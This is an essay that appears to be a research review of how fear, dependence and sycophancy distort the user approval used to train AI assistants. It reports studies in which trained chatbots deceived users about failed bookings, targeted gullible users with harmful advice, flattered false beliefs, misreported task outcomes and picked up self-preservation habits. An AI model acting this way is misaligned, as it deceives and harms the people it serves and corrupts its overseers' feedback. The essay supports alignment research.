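Training can turn a modest majority for A into a model that gives A almost every time. It also does harm before A wins a majority. With a quarter of claimants under pressure, B still wins most comparisons, but claimants get A more than twice as often as they would if everyone chose freely. A needs half of claimants to be under pressure to reach a majority only because the pressure here is exactly twice the private gap. If the pressure were worth +3.0, A would win a majority once about 22 percent of claimants felt it.

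More ratings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, since fearless claimants who preferred A by 0.5 would produce the same 62 percent. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses feedback that is biased on a small share of cases, and argues that an operator who can identify those cases needs far fewer ratings to correct the error. But the proposed procedure takes a majority vote among the ratings on those cases, so it helps only if the operator also knows the direction of the bias.

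### From a small tilt to a sycophantic model

The same mathematics applies when raters favour an answer for reasons other than fear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they compare answers that agree with it to answers that correct it. They prove that light optimization makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average reward is lower.

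Winning most comparisons isn't enough to give agreement the higher average, because strong preferences also count. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 55 percent of the time, but loses to a tenth, very clear correction 95 percent of the time. In the formula's units, its average lead over corrections that the model gives equally often is

(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11

Training would therefore reduce agreement. Stronger optimization can change this result, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may then outweigh the average.

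Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

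They suspect the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since someone who holds a mistaken belief may like to see it confirmed. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason to be cautious about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from the people who asked the questions.

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. If the agency applied this rule to A with every claimant under pressure, the penalty would be 0.5 and A would stay at half of the replies. Honest choices would have reduced A to 12 percent, and matching that would require a penalty of 1.0. The rule stops training from making the problem worse, but it doesn't recover what claimants would have taught the assistant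 if they had felt free to choose. It also requires a reliable way to detect the unwanted behaviour.

### A loop that needs no intention

So far, the share of claimants under pressure has been fixed, but the assistant's behaviour can change it. A wins 43 percent of comparisons if 20 percent of claimants feel the pressure, and 52 percent if 60 percent do. Anything the assistant does to frighten more claimants therefore increases approval of A, even though claimants' private opinions of both answers stay the same.

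For example, some replies might include the sentence "Your responses form part of your claim record." If claimants who read it gave higher ratings, reinforcement learning would make the sentence more common, just as it would a clearer explanation that raised ratings. This could happen even if the assistant had no plan to frighten anyone and no representation of fear, and even if the agency never noticed why the ratings had risen.

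Dependence can grow in a similar way. An assistant might write every letter for claimants without showing them how to write their own. After a year, the claimants would find it harder to manage alone and would have more to lose by annoying the agency. Training that scores each reply separately would probably not select for an effect this slow. But the agency could select for it by testing successive versions of the assistant and keeping whichever had the most returning users.

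Users who can leave limit this loop, because an operator that frightens or frustrates them eventually loses their business. The benefits agency has no such check. No published study appears to have documented a deployed system learning to frighten its users into approving. The available experiments test the broader claim that models trained on approval can learn harmful ways to get it.

### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

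In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated the conversations. After each round, the team trained the model with the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

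They tried four settings in which they expected trouble:

- **Therapy-talk:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or act violently, and liked replies that supported them.
- **Booking assistance:** the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error message.
- **Action advice:** users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
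- **Political questions:** users' questions revealed their opinions, and users liked agreement.

The original model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The trained chatbots encouraged a chef recovering from addiction to take heroin before a critic's visit, and falsely told a couple that their anniversary table was booked. They reassured a transplant patient that missing one dose of a vital drug would make little difference, and praised Stalin's use of violence.

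User approval was unreliable for a different reason in each of these settings. Booking users didn't know what had happened, while therapy-talk users sincerely liked bad advice. In action advice, the chatbot encouraged users toward an experience they enjoyed, and they rated it higher as a result, so the chatbot helped produce the approval that rewarded it.

The team also ran a version of therapy-talk in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. The chatbot had a record of each user's past conversations, from which it could infer traits such as gullibility. It learned to give most users good advice and the susceptible ones harmful advice. In one comparison, a user named Mateo sent the same message about his anger at work and at home. When his record suggested he was independent, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes. When it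 suggested he was gullible, the chatbot told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

An operator looking at average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss harm confined to 2 percent of users. A benefits assistant would have more information for targeting users than the chatbot did, because a claim file records illness, income and past disputes. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them individually.

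The remedies helped only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75 percent of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. For instance, it suggested to one film fan that subtitles might be too tiring for a whole weekend.

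Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after the harmful training. Adding safety examples could improve those scores without making therapy-style conversations safer, so a developer might believe the remedy had worked.

Williams and colleagues also let models write out reasoning that users couldn't see. Some of it looked like deliberate manipulation. More often, the models produced distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded. This is consistent with the view that harmful behaviour can develop without the model planning it.

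All the users were simulated, and the team instructed them to reward harmful behaviour in these settings. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such ratings, but not how often real users give them. Williams and colleagues answer that even a tiny minority of such users would be enough. That is a good reply if a system can identify the minority, though real users' records may reveal less than those in the experiment. None of the simulated users feared the chatbot, so the results apply only by analogy to approval given out of fear.

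### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

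Besides the reward based on thumbs ratings, the update included changes to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also thought user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

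Giving thumbs ratings more weight can change which answer the combined reward favors, even if nobody's opinion of either answer changes. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 higher. If thumbs ratings have 10 percent of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. At 50 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. The order reverses when the weight on thumbs ratings passes 40 percent.

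OpenAI never published a test that separated the effect of the thumbs reward from the other changes, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. Because most ChatGPT users could leave and had little to fear from giving a thumbs-down, the episode is better evidence about what users like in the short term than about how power affects their approval. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, so it had only its expert testers' doubts to set against the favourable results from users.

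OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests and an optional early trial. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could catch flattery that users tire of. But later ratings aren't necessarily more trustworthy, because people who have used a system for months have had longer to become attached to it, as the four-week trials of warm chatbots suggest.

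### Bad habits that come with good answers

Training can also reward a behaviour that no rater wanted, if it tends to appear in otherwise good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme example, a model that responded to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't.

GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 percent of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. For human raters, the figures were 36 percent and 1.3 percent. The raters didn't prefer these answers because they mentioned AI, but the data included only which answer they chose.

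A reward model trained on the rankings favoured the version mentioning AI in 77 percent of pairs with otherwise similar content. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19 percent to nearly all. The team also tested models with other habits, including promoting brands, claiming that one sex is superior and seeking self-preservation. All nine habits became more common when the team selected the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers.

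In the agency's case, the clearest explanations might also discourage claimants from contacting an official. Claimants would choose them for their clarity, but training would reinforce the discouragement too. If claimants then lost touch with officials and relied more on the assistant, the loop between dependence and approval could begin even if no rater was afraid.

The bias needn't affect much of the data. When 5 percent of the comparisons in an ordinary preference dataset paired a good answer mentioning AI with a rejected answer that didn't, selection amplified the habit of mentioning AI about as much as it did with the original data. But when answers with and without the habit were equally good, the habit didn't spread. This suggests that developers should give raters good answers without the unwanted behaviour, so that raters don't have to accept the behaviour to get a good answer.

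Cleaner reward models weren't enough on their own to stop the habit of using the word "AI". Four independent models that didn't favour the word still selected answers containing it, because those answers were better. Of three methods for making reward models more robust, one allowed the habit to reach 100 percent, while the other two kept it to 59 and 67 percent but improved the answers much less. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining eventually suppressed the habit, again with smaller gains in quality.

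The mechanism doesn't require a model to know that it is in training, though the word "tampering" suggests a deliberate act. Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and bias on purpose, and they consider it an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### Do people simply prefer agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people's liking for flattery is too simple an explanation of how human feedback affects flattery in models. They scored how strongly answers validated users' claims in three preference datasets: Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

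In three preference datasets, people chose the more validating answer somewhat more often than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating. When they differed, people preferred the more validating one about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52 percent in Community Alignment.

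Much of this preference was also reasonable. The difference was often large when the user's claim was correct, and a rater who prefers an answer that confirms a correct claim isn't asking for flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the difference was 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where people should have been more willing to accept correction. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred less validation.

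These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that the reward models they tested favoured agreement on a substantial minority of questions. Strong optimization can worsen a bias that appears on only some questions, even if the average preference is weak. A model trained mainly on correct claims might also learn that agreement is good in general, and then agree with mistaken users too.

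Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy or supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points more common than when the instructions played those values down, though the team had picked values likely to have this effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training.

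The study is good evidence against a strong, universal preference for flattery. It is weaker evidence about benefit claimants, because the people who compared answers for these datasets didn't depend on the model for money or fear its operator. A claimant could prefer to hear the truth and still choose the answer that seems safest.

### Which preferences should count?

When approval is falsified, a developer at least knows that the data should have recorded private approval. If the system changes private approval, the developer has to decide whether to serve the person's preferences from before or after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem mathematically.

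In their model, the world has a state and the person has a "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both. The person's cognitive state determines how much they value each action, so the same sequence of events can score well by their old preferences and badly by their new ones.

The main example is Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy content. Seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his initial preferences, but later exposures score +100 each, so the total after three exposures is +100. The table shows the best policy for a system that plans at least three steps ahead.

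| Preferences used to judge the system | If Bob starts out disliking conspiracies | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Don't show them | Keep showing them |
| Current at each moment | Show them | Keep showing them |
| Final | Show them | Keep showing them |

Judging by initial preferences protects Bob in only one of the two cases. If he had begun to lose interest in conspiracies, the best policy by that standard would be to draw him back in, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Another character, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life, however unhappy he was.

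Although judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment seems more respectful of the person having the experience, it gives the system a reason to accept some early dissatisfaction if it can later create preferences that are easier to satisfy. Recommendation systems that maximize clicks over time are close to this case.

Judging a system by people's final preferences has the advantage of hindsight, because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But objections that the system removes along the way don't count against it. Even if it acts only once, its best policy is to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider standard training on human feedback similar to this approach, since people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them. A claimant's star rating at the end of a chat has the same weakness.

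Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. A short planning horizon can make slow manipulation impossible or unrewarding, but it can also hide later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon reveals that loss, but it also gives the system time to benefit from changing the user.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find no general solution. One objective evaluates the system by the preferences people would have had without it. This avoids treating Bob's conversion as a success, but it leaves little room for education or therapy that improves on how someone would otherwise have developed.

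They propose a more cautious test of their own. A system may act only if the outcome is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one where any change that is better according to some of those preferences is worse according to others. A tutor could pass if the student would value the lessons under both their old and new preferences. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because his two sets of preferences conflict.

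### Limits on changing people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this test would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They think systems can't avoid influencing people, so developers should decide which changes are acceptable. Their proposal uses higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which wants to have or act on. Someone who craves cigarettes, for instance, may want to be free of the craving.

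The system would still try to improve the user's wellbeing, but only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between the user's immediate wants, goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the user should not reject what happened when looking back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the user's preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
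- **Epistemic integrity:** the system must not increase factual errors that shape the user's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when the system is unsure what the user wants, it should keep the user's options open.

These constraints allow more than the cautious test does. A system could gradually introduce Bob to unfamiliar political arguments, even if he would now rather avoid them, as long as it didn't mislead him. The constraints would rule out conspiracy content if it gave him false beliefs.

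Reflective endorsement is a weaker protection, because Kanwal and Tran evaluate it from the person's final state. Once converted, Bob would endorse his conversion, so this constraint has the same flaw as judging by final preferences. Most of the protection would have to come from the limits on influence and false belief.

Bounded influence depends heavily on the baseline. If the agency compares claimants with people who have no assistant and no office, it may count much of their adaptation to the closure as normal, but the same adaptation will look like influence if it compares them with people who can still visit an office. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline varies, and suggest a human tutor as a possible comparison for educational software. They admit that comparing with no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since helping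 that person may require a large change.

The constraints may not express users' higher-order preferences, because Kanwal and Tran chose them and describe them as one possible set. An operator could instead ask users in advance which kinds of influence they would accept, but the answers wouldn't settle every case. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her earlier request is a reason to hesitate, since she may be giving in to a craving, but she may also have sensibly decided that the rule was too strict.

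Higher-order preferences can also adapt to power. In Enoch's example, a woman who starves herself for her husband wholeheartedly endorses her wish to do so, and a system that relied on her endorsement would help to keep her hungry. No experiment has yet tested Kanwal and Tran's framework, which also leaves open how to measure preferences or set the limits. A system would have to infer users' higher-order preferences from their behaviour, feedback and language, all of which it may already have changed.

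## Deciding how much weight an approval signal deserves

An agency that limits how its assistant may influence claimants still has to interpret thousands of five-star ratings. Some claimants gave them out of fear, others because the office had closed, and some ratings are sincere and deserved. The agency can't sort them one by one, but it can work out how much a rating from someone in the claimants' position should change its mind.

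Approval is evidence that a system is good, in the sense of serving its users well, only if people are more likely to approve of a good system than a bad one. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

strength of approval = P(approve | system good) / P(approve | system bad)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. We update the odds that the system is good by multiplying them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so approval that people would give to any system is no evidence that this one is good.

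### Five stars from a frightened user

Suppose the agency starts with even odds that its assistant is good. The approval rates in this table are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| | Approve if it's good | Approve if it's bad | Chance it's good after one approval | Chance it's good after one disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Pressured users | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

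For free users, the ratio for approval is 0.80/0.30 = 2.67, so the odds become 2.67 to 1, or 73 percent. For pressured users, it is 0.95/0.85 = 1.12, so approval barely moves the agency's estimate from 50 percent. For disapproval, the ratios are 0.20/0.70 = 0.29 for free users and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for pressured users, so a complaint from a pressured user lowers the odds almost as much as one from a free user.

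Pressure makes approval lose more information than criticism does, because it turns critics into approvers and seldom does the reverse. In this example, it silences 75 percent of the people who would have criticised a good assistant and 79 percent of those who would have criticised a bad one. The few remaining complaints therefore come from much the same mix of good and bad assistants as before, but the approvals now include everyone who gave in.

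If users rate independently, about nine approvals from pressured users provide as much evidence as one from a free user, and one complaint from a pressured user cancels about ten approvals from other pressured users. An approval rate therefore counts in the assistant's favour only above about 91 percent among pressured users, compared with about 56 percent among free users. An agency whose users are pressured would have more reason to worry at 88 percent approval than a software company whose users are free would at 65 percent.

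Thousands of real users may share the same habit or mistake, so their ratings aren't independent, and a large number of ratings proves less than this arithmetic suggests. The agency would also have to estimate its own probabilities. To do so, it could ask for ratings of versions whose errors it has already audited, or compare ordinary ratings with private ones.

Pressured users also rarely complain. If ten of them rate a bad assistant, there is still a one in five chance that none complains.

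### When criticism means less

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment (2026)* argues for negative feedback for a reason unrelated to fear. It argues that when people choose the better of two answers, training can't separate quality from agreement with the user, and that more data of the same kind won't help. But criticism has a similar flaw, since a user can mark an answer down for correcting them.

Criticism also loses its value if people fear a bad system more than a good one. Suppose fear cut the complaint rate for a bad assistant from 70 percent to 5 percent, the same as for a good one. Approval and disapproval would then both have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agency could learn nothing from either.

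Organised protest is another exception. If 500 call-centre workers agree at a meeting to mark the scoring program down, the employer should count this as closer to one complaint than 500, because some of them are following the decision rather than reporting their own experience. The employer still shouldn't dismiss it, since people often organise because complaining alone is dangerous. Strong enough pressure from colleagues can also make praise the riskier answer. Suppose workers shame anyone who defends the program, so that only 15 percent would approve of a good program and 5 percent of a bad one. A single approval would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, raising the probability that the program is good from 50 to 75 percent.

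People may also complain to gain something. If complaining gets claimants a faster review by an official, perhaps 60 percent would complain about a good assistant and 80 percent about a bad one. Each complaint would lower the agency's belief that the assistant is good only from 50 to 43 percent. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* notes that earlier work on training with conflicting preferences assumed truthful feedback, and proposes a method that resists strategic answers without paying people to be honest.

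An operator can also reward criticism, for instance by paying testers for every fault they find, which gives them a reason to report doubtful faults. A critic's motive matters less if the operator can check the report. A claimant who says that the assistant misread the date on a letter may want a faster review, but the operator can check the letter.

### What makes approval trustworthy

An operator rarely knows the probabilities in the formula but can often tell what would reduce the difference between them. Seven conditions help maintain that difference.

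Users should be able to say no without penalty, because even slight social pressure can mislead a system that learns from them. *Learning through Discernment (2026)* describes a small language model that trained each night on attempts its simulated users had apparently found successful. Like real people, some of these users thanked the model warmly for trying and then gave up. In three of five runs, the software that interpreted their replies mistook one to three of these farewells for success on the first night. In those runs, the model's exam scores collapsed to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

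A real exit option makes continued use informative, because dissatisfied users could have gone elsewhere. The operator still has to count those who do.

Users who have experienced alternatives can compare the system with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments by about 54,000 Reddit users. Some had noticed ChatGPT was flattering them when they tried the same prompt on a rival system or compared its answers with those of an earlier version.

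Users who have no other model for comparison may rely on the operator's description. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, after showing them a page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. People who expected a stronger model had a higher opinion of it before they began. After three tasks, this difference in opinion had shrunk but not disappeared, although the description had not affected the quality of their work. An agency could therefore raise its assistant's ratings by advertising it as the most advanced available.

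Whoever collects the rating should have no power over the user. An independent ombudsman can promise claimants anonymity more credibly than the office that pays their claims, and has less to lose if the results are bad.

Users also need to know what followed from the system's answer, or at least whether it was true. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, showed people two copies of a ChatGPT answer, one of which marked the true and false statements. People chose the unmarked copy 60 percent of the time. Another group had to judge afterwards whether a sentence in their chosen copy was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They chose the unmarked copy only 51 percent of the time. The same requirement hardly affected the choice between a confident falsehood and an admission of ignorance. The share preferring the falsehood was 70 percent without the requirement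 and 68 percent with it.

Users who can't check a result may reward a system for misreporting it. *PersonaCUABench (2026)* tests AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users. In one group of 205 cases where the agents fell short, satisfaction averaged 3.47 out of 5 when they misreported the outcome and 3.13 when they didn't.

Approval deserves more weight if it lasts after the user has spent some time away from the system. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency over time as one mark of a real preference. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart. A break also lets habit and passing moods fade. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lifted people's mood more than cold ones did,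 but the lift shrank with repeated use.

Without a break in use, it is easy to confuse familiarity with quality. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Their impressions of its competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A company that compared long-standing users' ratings of an old version with newcomers' ratings of a new one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which version was better.

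Stable approval is weak evidence on its own, because a claimant who has fully adapted to a closed office will give the same answer every year. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent while measuring something the developer didn't ask about.

Approval should also agree with outcomes, but often it doesn't. *From Task Success to Productive Success (2026)* reports that in one dataset of people working with AI, the quality of the work had a correlation of only 0.03 with satisfaction and 0.14 with people's ratings of the outcome. Morabito and colleagues found that people's opinions of a model changed according to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, not how well they had done.

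Even following a system's advice doesn't show that the advice helped. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's. One conversation may be too little to change anyone's wellbeing, so the result is only weak evidence that the advice was bad.

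### Four users compared

The table applies the seven conditions to the claimant, the companion-app user, the call-centre worker whose calls a program scores, and the programmer.

| | Claimant | Companion-app user | Scored worker | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of saying no | Perhaps a slower or harsher decision | Guilt, or fear of losing the app | Perhaps worse shifts | Almost none |
| Exit option | None | Easy in practice, painful for some | Only by changing jobs | A rival in the same editor |
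| Experience of alternatives | Only those who used the office | Varies, and often limited | Perhaps a human supervisor | Usually several tools |
| Who collects the rating | The agency that decides the claim | The company that sells the app | The employer | A company with little power over the user |
| Knowledge of consequences | Very little before the decision | Slow effects that are hard to notice | Sees the shifts, but perhaps not the scoring errors | Quick test results, but hidden faults appear later |
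| Stability after time away | Hard to test while the claim is open | Testable after a break | Testable after a spell without scoring | Easy to test |
| Outcomes to compare | Errors, appeals, late payments | Wellbeing, time with other people, regret | Independent checks of scored calls | Working code, time spent, later faults |
| Best use of approval | Ask again safely after the decision | Give instant praise little weight and ask after a break | Ask again through an outside body | Keep it, and check speed and faults |

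These judgements apply to people's positions rather than to kinds of people. A programmer whose employer requires them to use a particular assistant and reads their feedback is in a position closer to the scored worker's. A claimant who used the office for years, knows the outcome of their claim and answers an ombudsman's anonymous survey meets most of the conditions.

The programmer can also be wrong. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work (2026)* cites a study in which experienced developers, who were free to say what they thought, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but a company that wants to know how much time its tool saves should still measure it.

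### Choosing a remedy

An operator that doubts its approval signal can keep it, give it less weight, collect it again under safer conditions, or measure something else.

The programmer's ratings of whether an answer was useful are worth keeping, and so are most complaints from claimants, even when the agency distrusts their praise. If an agency deleted every rating from claimants because claimants depend on the agency, it would lose its best evidence of what had gone wrong.

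An operator can easily give approval less weight using data it already has, but this helps only if it also has a better source. In the earlier example of the two refusal letters, frightened claimants chose the reassuring explanation 62 percent of the time, although only 38 percent would have chosen it freely. If every choice counts half as much, the result is still 62 percent. If people with the same private preferences but no fear supply three quarters of the total weight, the result falls to 44 percent, which is still above the true 38 percent.

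Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people who have no real preference, changing the way of asking when people make up a preference on the spot, and fixing the questionnaire when it caused the problem. A frightened claimant fits none of these cases exactly, since they may have a clear preference and understand the question. The fault is still in the conditions of asking, so the closest match is to ask again under different conditions.

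Asking again costs more and takes longer, but it can recover information that reweighting can't. The agency could have an independent body run the form, wait to ask until the claim is settled, or occasionally use a list experiment. These changes address fear, but if a preference adapted to the closure of the office, the agency would also have to bring back that option.

Another measure is best when users can't know the answer. An audit of files would reveal how often the assistant overlooked a hospital letter that claimants never knew it had received, but even a private survey of claimants would not. Other measures have their own limits, though. Few appeals may mean either that the decisions were good or that claimants were too tired to appeal.

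### Ratings given after the consequences

One way to ask again is to wait until users know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much difference this makes. It argues that people who rate an answer immediately are partly rating how well they expect things to turn out. A chatbot advising a shopper can raise that expectation without improving the purchase.

Liang and colleagues give a purchase a value of −1 if it doesn't meet the shopper's requirement, and up to +1 if it does, depending on the price. Buying nothing is worth 0. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the chatbot falsely says that one model has it, and the shopper is 90 percent sure this is true, the purchase seems to be worth

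0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The product is actually worth −1 to the shopper. With an honest chatbot, the shopper would buy nothing, which is worth 0. The shopper would therefore reward the lie if they gave feedback immediately, but punish it if they gave feedback after delivery.

Waiting for real consequences can be slow, and exposing people to bad ones to collect ratings would be wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore trained chatbots with simulated hindsight. A language model simulated a shopper who decided what to buy, learned whether the item met the requirement and only then judged the service. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on judgements the simulated shopper made before learning the outcome. As these other chatbots were trained, satisfaction rose while the real value to shoppers fell.

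They then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who shopped for items with features they couldn't see. Each person rated the chatbot out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their assigned requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
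| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

A company that compared only the ratings users gave before they saw the outcome would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, and might have released the worse one. The participants were shopping for a product that met a requirement the researchers had set, so a single missing feature made the mistake obvious. Hindsight would probably help less where consequences are slow, mixed or hard to trace to a single answer.

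Even when simulated hindsight is imperfect, a chatbot can't raise its score by making the forecast rosier if the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said. But the operator could still choose a simulator that makes outcomes look better than they are. A benefits agency, for example, might use one in which every wrongly refused claimant appeals and wins.

Real hindsight also depends on people recognising what happened. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which Claude users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and many had acted on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most still expressed belief rather than regret. Asking these people again would have produced more approval. A hindsight rating works for a television because the buyer can check the resolution on the box, but someone with a false belief about a neighbour gets no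 similar correction.

For the benefits agency, the best time to ask claimants to rate the assistant would be after the appeal deadline. An independent body could first tell each claimant which documents the assistant used, which it missed and what an official later corrected. As with any rating collected after a decision, the body should keep the answers anonymous and report those from successful and refused claimants separately.

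### Developers' policies on dependence

Developers have begun to treat some kinds of dependence as a problem even when users like it. OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI to the standard safety tests for its future models, and says that ChatGPT should guide people towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate. Under the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, ChatGPT should support users' ties with other people, even if a user regards it as a companion.

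Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company calls a crucial part of training, Claude shouldn't encourage reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for working code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. In its work on disempowerment, Anthropic also distinguishes someone who asks whether to send a message now from someone who delegates every decision.

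These policies are examples of using another measure, since a reply that encourages someone to rely on ChatGPT for all their company could get a thumbs-up and still fail a safety test. This matters for the companion-app user because approval may be least reliable when users are most attached. *Living with AI Companions (2026)* surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so it doesn't settle what caused the decline. But 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots. It is worth asking people like them, who have had time away, whether they are glad they stopped.

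Tests for emotional reliance do little to protect the claimant, who may feel nothing for the assistant and still depend on it for rent money. Reflective endorsement isn't a complete safeguard either, since people can come to endorse what they are stuck with. Changing the assistant's manner can't give the claimant an alternative or an independent way to appeal, so the operator has to provide one.

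### Does discounting silence people?

The agency would give the claimant's approval much less weight than the programmer's, even though the claimant could lose their income and the programmer risks losing only an afternoon. A system trained on ratings weighted this way would come to suit the people who need it least, because those with the most at stake would have the least influence on it. Suppose 200 of a service's 1,000 users depend on it. If the operator counts each of their choices as a quarter of anyone else's, these users make up a fifth of the total but have only about 6 percent of the influence.

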